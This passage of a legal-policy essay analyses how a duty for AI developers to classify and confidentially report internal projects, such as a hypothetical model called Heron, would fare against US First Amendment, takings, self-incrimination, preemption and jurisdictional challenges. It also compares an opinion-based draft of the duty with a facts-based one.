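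A regulator could reduce or waive a company's fine for confessing and still leave it liable to the people it injures. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with safety regulation. If that is right, a company that broke the rules and then confessed has no better claim to immunity than one that complied. A company that receives a reduced fine should also still have to take the precautions it avoided. If Heron should have been classified as High since May, its developer could pay a reduced fine for the delay but would have to start monitoring the model at the High level immediately.

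## Legal limits in the United States

A developer that didn't want to rate a project's risk could challenge the law in court. Its best argument would probably rest on the First Amendment. The amendment prevents the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them, and it also protects companies. If the law made a developer call its own project dangerous, the developer could argue that the government was forcing it to express an opinion it didn't hold.

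Governments routinely require reports, such as tax returns and accident reports, and few of these requirements face a serious constitutional challenge. When one does, the result usually depends on which of three tests the court applies.

| Test | What the government must show | Typical use for compelled statements |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service |
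| Intermediate | The rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary | Other commercial speech |
| Strict | The interest is compelling and no less restrictive rule would serve it | Opinions on controversial subjects |

### Two California reporting laws

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against two laws that required companies to file reports. Those decisions would bind a federal trial court in California hearing a challenge to SB 53.

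The first law, from 2022, applied to online businesses whose services children were likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to write a report on whether the service could harm children, for instance by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks. It had to give the report to the state's attorney general on request. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

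In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the court blocked the reports, reasoning that a business can't estimate how much harmful material children will see without first deciding what is harmful. If a student researched eating disorders for school and the service then recommended more material on the subject, the business would have to judge whether that material was harmful and then limit it, which the court thought would turn companies into censors for the state. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment applies even when only the government sees the speech. The court applied strict scrutiny, which the law failed because California could have tried less restrictive measures, such as encouraging voluntary content filters.

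The second law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to describe their policies on this content and count the posts they had flagged. A company could answer that it had no definition, but Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concluded that even that answer would reveal the company's opinion on a contentious issue. The court again applied the strict test, and California didn't argue that the law could pass it. The court suggested that companies might instead disclose whether they moderated a category, without having to define it, but didn't decide whether requiring this would be lawful.

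Both decisions were early findings that the companies were likely to win, not final judgments. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026), the same judges returned to the children's law in March 2026, upholding part of a later order against it and lifting the rest.

### How a report on Heron differs

In NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies measure and disclose the particular risk that children would see disfavoured speech. It rejected a broader reading, writing that a duty to measure and disclose certain other types of risk "might not create a problem". Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, argues that the decision nevertheless casts doubt on other laws that require risk assessments, including laws on AI. If this is right, many existing laws are open to challenge, since the National Law Review counts 18 state privacy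 laws that require assessments of high-risk data processing.

A report that the model Heron can launch training runs without approval describes what it can do to a company's computers, without anyone having to decide which ideas are fit for children. Keeping the report confidential also helps a little, because the company doesn't have to criticise itself in public, but it doesn't remove the First Amendment question.

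The distinction is less clear for other hazards. A model's biology rating may depend on whether it would explain to a novice how to make a pathogen. A developer could argue that this is a judgement about harmful content, like the one in the NetChoice case. It could also argue that the danger of AI is politically controversial, and that a company whose leaders consider catastrophic risk a myth shouldn't have to describe it in the government's terms. This argument seems weaker when the criteria are concrete, but a court might accept it if a law simply required developers to say how dangerous a project was.

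### The gap left by a case on drug prices

A 2025 decision about drug prices is a better guide to how a classification duty would fare. An Oregon law requires manufacturers to report on drugs that cost at least $100 a month and have risen in price by 10% or more in a year. Manufacturers must disclose their costs, revenue and profits, and the factors behind the increase. Their association, PhRMA, claimed that the law compelled them to speak.

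In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) ruled for Oregon. She treated the reports as commercial speech, so she applied the intermediate test and found that the law passed. She also read the two 2024 decisions narrowly, as cases about subjective opinions on political or ideological questions. She thought courts should apply the strict test to a report for the government only when it requires such opinions. Two other federal appeals courts had already taken this approach, in cases about tax forms and investment managers' quarterly filings. But Koh didn't need to adopt the rule, because Oregon won with or without it.

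A confidential report on Heron might be neither commercial speech nor a political opinion. Koh's commercial-speech ruling depended on the drugs being for sale and on the reports helping buyers negotiate. Nobody can buy Heron, and the report wouldn't help anyone choose a product. The report would probably face a lenient test under the rule Koh prefers, but the strict test under the rule PhRMA prefers, which applies to any compelled report that isn't commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit hasn't settled which rule is right.

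The Supreme Court may do so. PhRMA has asked it to review the decision, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and in June 2026 the Court asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, notes that the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also filed a brief, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026).

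### xAI's challenge to a training-data law

xAI has also sued California directly, over a law called AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

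On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, CAIDP expected a decision later that year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

The March ruling is only mildly encouraging for a classification duty. AB 2013 covers systems the public can use, so California can defend it as information for consumers. It couldn't defend a confidential entry on Heron that way, but confidentiality would remove most of xAI's complaint about trade secrets. No one seems to have sued over SB 53 itself, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

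### When disclosure takes a company's property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides for sale. The law on confidentiality had changed over the years, so the Court's answer on whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto submitted the data.

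| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Would later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would protect data that a company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it destroyed enough of the data's value |
| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No |

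The promise in the middle period mattered because it gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it decided to invest in the research and hand over the results. A general criminal law against leaks by officials didn't create the same expectation, since it banned only disclosures that the government hadn't authorised. Even where there was a taking, the Court didn't forbid disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

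A confidential filing on Heron would therefore not normally be a taking, because the developer could still keep the secret from its competitors. Publishing the filing could be a taking. Suppose Heron's cheaper training method is worth $300 million, and the developer describes it in a report under a statute that promises confidentiality. If the legislature later orders the regulator to publish old reports, the government might owe the developer most of that amount. The promise makes companies more willing to file, but it also makes changing the policy later expensive.

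Legislators might try to avoid this by warning companies from the start that the regulator could publish their reports. Such a warning worked for pesticide data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knowingly gave up some secrecy in exchange for permission to sell a hazardous product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to farmers selling raisins, because selling ordinary produce isn't a special government benefit. A developer using Heron in its own offices gets no permit in return for its report, so it could argue that it never agreed to such an exchange. The government could reply that a frontier model is more like a hazardous product than ordinary produce.

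The Oregon drug law raises the same question, because it lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's claim that any such publication would be a taking. PhRMA (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that drug companies can never have a protected expectation of secrecy. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court whether this is true of all highly regulated industries. AI developers have a much shorter history of regulation than drug makers, so their expectations of secrecy may be stronger.

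Oregon's experience also shows how many trade secret claims a regulator might have to handle. By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, and Oregon had published none of them. At that rate, the five developers in the earlier example would make about 875 claims a year in their 200 full reports. A regulator that kept every report confidential wouldn't have to rule on these claims.

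### Self-incrimination and the executive who signs

A false report on Heron could lead to prosecution, but a company can't refuse to file on the ground that the report might incriminate it. The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects only individual people. The Supreme Court denied it to corporations in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), partly because a state creates a corporation and must be able to examine how it uses its powers.

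Executives can't use their own privilege to protect the company's records either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that a company's president had to hand over its documents even if they incriminated him. Prosecutors couldn't tell a jury that he personally had handed them over, but they could use the documents' contents.

An executive can still refuse to give testimony that would incriminate him or her personally, which complicates requiring a signed certification. Suppose a research chief knowingly left Heron off the list in May and now has to certify the next list. An honest correction could become evidence of the earlier crime. The privilege against self-incrimination might let the research chief stay silent, but it wouldn't excuse signing a false certification. The company would probably have to appoint another officer who could sign without incriminating themselves,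 and a sensible law would allow this.

### State laws and federal power

A state that required companies to classify their projects and report the results might also have to defend that requirement against federal efforts to override it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again to block enforcement that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

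In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome state AI laws, including any whose reporting requirements might violate the First Amendment. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

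The order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override one, and so can an agency using powers Congress has given it, but a communications regulator probably doesn't have such powers over AI development. The order's main practical effect is to give states a reason to expect lawsuits and lost funding.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state requirement to classify internal projects would be an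 obvious target of that ban, more so than a state law on how employers use AI in hiring. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, House members introduced a separate bipartisan bill with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). SB 53 is still in force, and California's December bill to expand it suggests that legislators there expect it to stay in force. A federal classification law could settle the conflict by stating clearly whether states may add their own requirements, but it would face the same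 First Amendment and property claims as a state law.

### Two drafts of the duty

The wording of the duty may matter more than who enacts it. One version could ask for an opinion:

> For each internal project, the developer shall state whether the project poses a low, medium or high danger to the public, and explain why.

Another could ask for facts:

> For each internal project, the developer shall report the model's results on the tests in Schedule 1 and every action in Schedule 2 that the model can take without a person's approval. The regulator shall calculate the risk level from these answers.

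Under the first draft, Heron's developer might write that the danger is medium because a monitor checks every training run. Under the second, the developer would report that Heron can do several days' work alone and launch training runs. The regulator would then multiply 3 by 4 on the earlier grid and record the project as High. The developer could disagree in a comment, but it wouldn't have to call its own project dangerous.

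| Issue | Opinion draft | Facts draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Exposed to the objections in both 2024 decisions | Much safer, though the strict test remains possible |
| Trade secrets | Fewer, unless the explanation is detailed | More, so a promise of confidentiality matters more |
| Proof of a false report | Difficult, because the company can call it an honest judgement | Easier, from logs and test records |
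| Dangers nobody anticipated | The company can describe them | Missing unless the schedules cover them |

If a court applied the strict test to the opinion draft, the government would have to explain why it couldn't have asked for facts instead, which would be hard because the facts draft does that. Judges' opinions on both sides of the Oregon case also support the facts draft. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented in part, thought it was unconstitutional to make companies explain their pricing strategy, but he accepted the duty to report basic facts such as prices and sales revenue. Koh added that when the state chooses the categories on a form, any message in them belongs to the state, as with nutrition labels.

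Even the facts draft could face the strict test if the Supreme Court sided with PhRMA. The draft would have a reasonable chance of passing that test, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and a confidential list of facts is a modest way to pursue it. But governments seldom win under this test, and developers would argue that inspections or voluntary agreements could serve that interest with less compelled speech.

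The drawback of the facts draft is that it omits the judgement of the people who know the project best. The three researchers who discovered a cheap training method could complete both schedules truthfully without mentioning it. Legislators could recover some of that judgement by asking which risk level the company's staff had already assigned, and when. Koh reasoned that a manufacturer can report the factors behind a past price increase as historical fact, without giving a new opinion, and the same may be true of a past risk rating. However, the court in X Corp. objected even to reports on policies that companies had already written.

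A prudent drafter would put any question that asks for a company's opinion in a separate section, and add a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes that section down. The children's law had no such clause, and the court blocked several other provisions because their wording referred to the reports. If a statute required monitoring only for projects that the company had rated High, a successful challenge to the rating requirement could end the monitoring too. A duty to monitor any model that can launch training runs would survive that challenge.

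### Work done in another state or abroad

A developer might also try to avoid the duty by moving Heron. The RAISE Act applies only to models with a link to New York, so a model that staff develop and use entirely in Texas might not be covered, even if the company sells other products in New York. Oregon's drug law is similarly limited to manufacturers whose drugs are sold in the state.

States can still influence much of what happens outside their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. By analogy, California could probably require a report on an internal model in Nevada if that model had written training data for a product sold in California. This would cover Heron once the smaller commercial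 model came out in November. Before then, the state would need another connection, such as a company headquarters in California or engineers there who used Heron remotely. Courts have not decided how far a state can go when neither the model nor anything made with it enters the state.

Congress can regulate conduct abroad if it says so clearly, and federal tax law already requires American companies to report on their foreign subsidiaries. A federal statute could make a developer list every project at any company it controls, so moving a project to a subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't take it off the list. The government could fine the parent company and prosecute executives in the United States for a false report. But American inspectors couldn't enter a data centre in Singapore without permission, and the government would have no practical way to make a foreign developer report if it had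 no staff, assets or customers in the United States.
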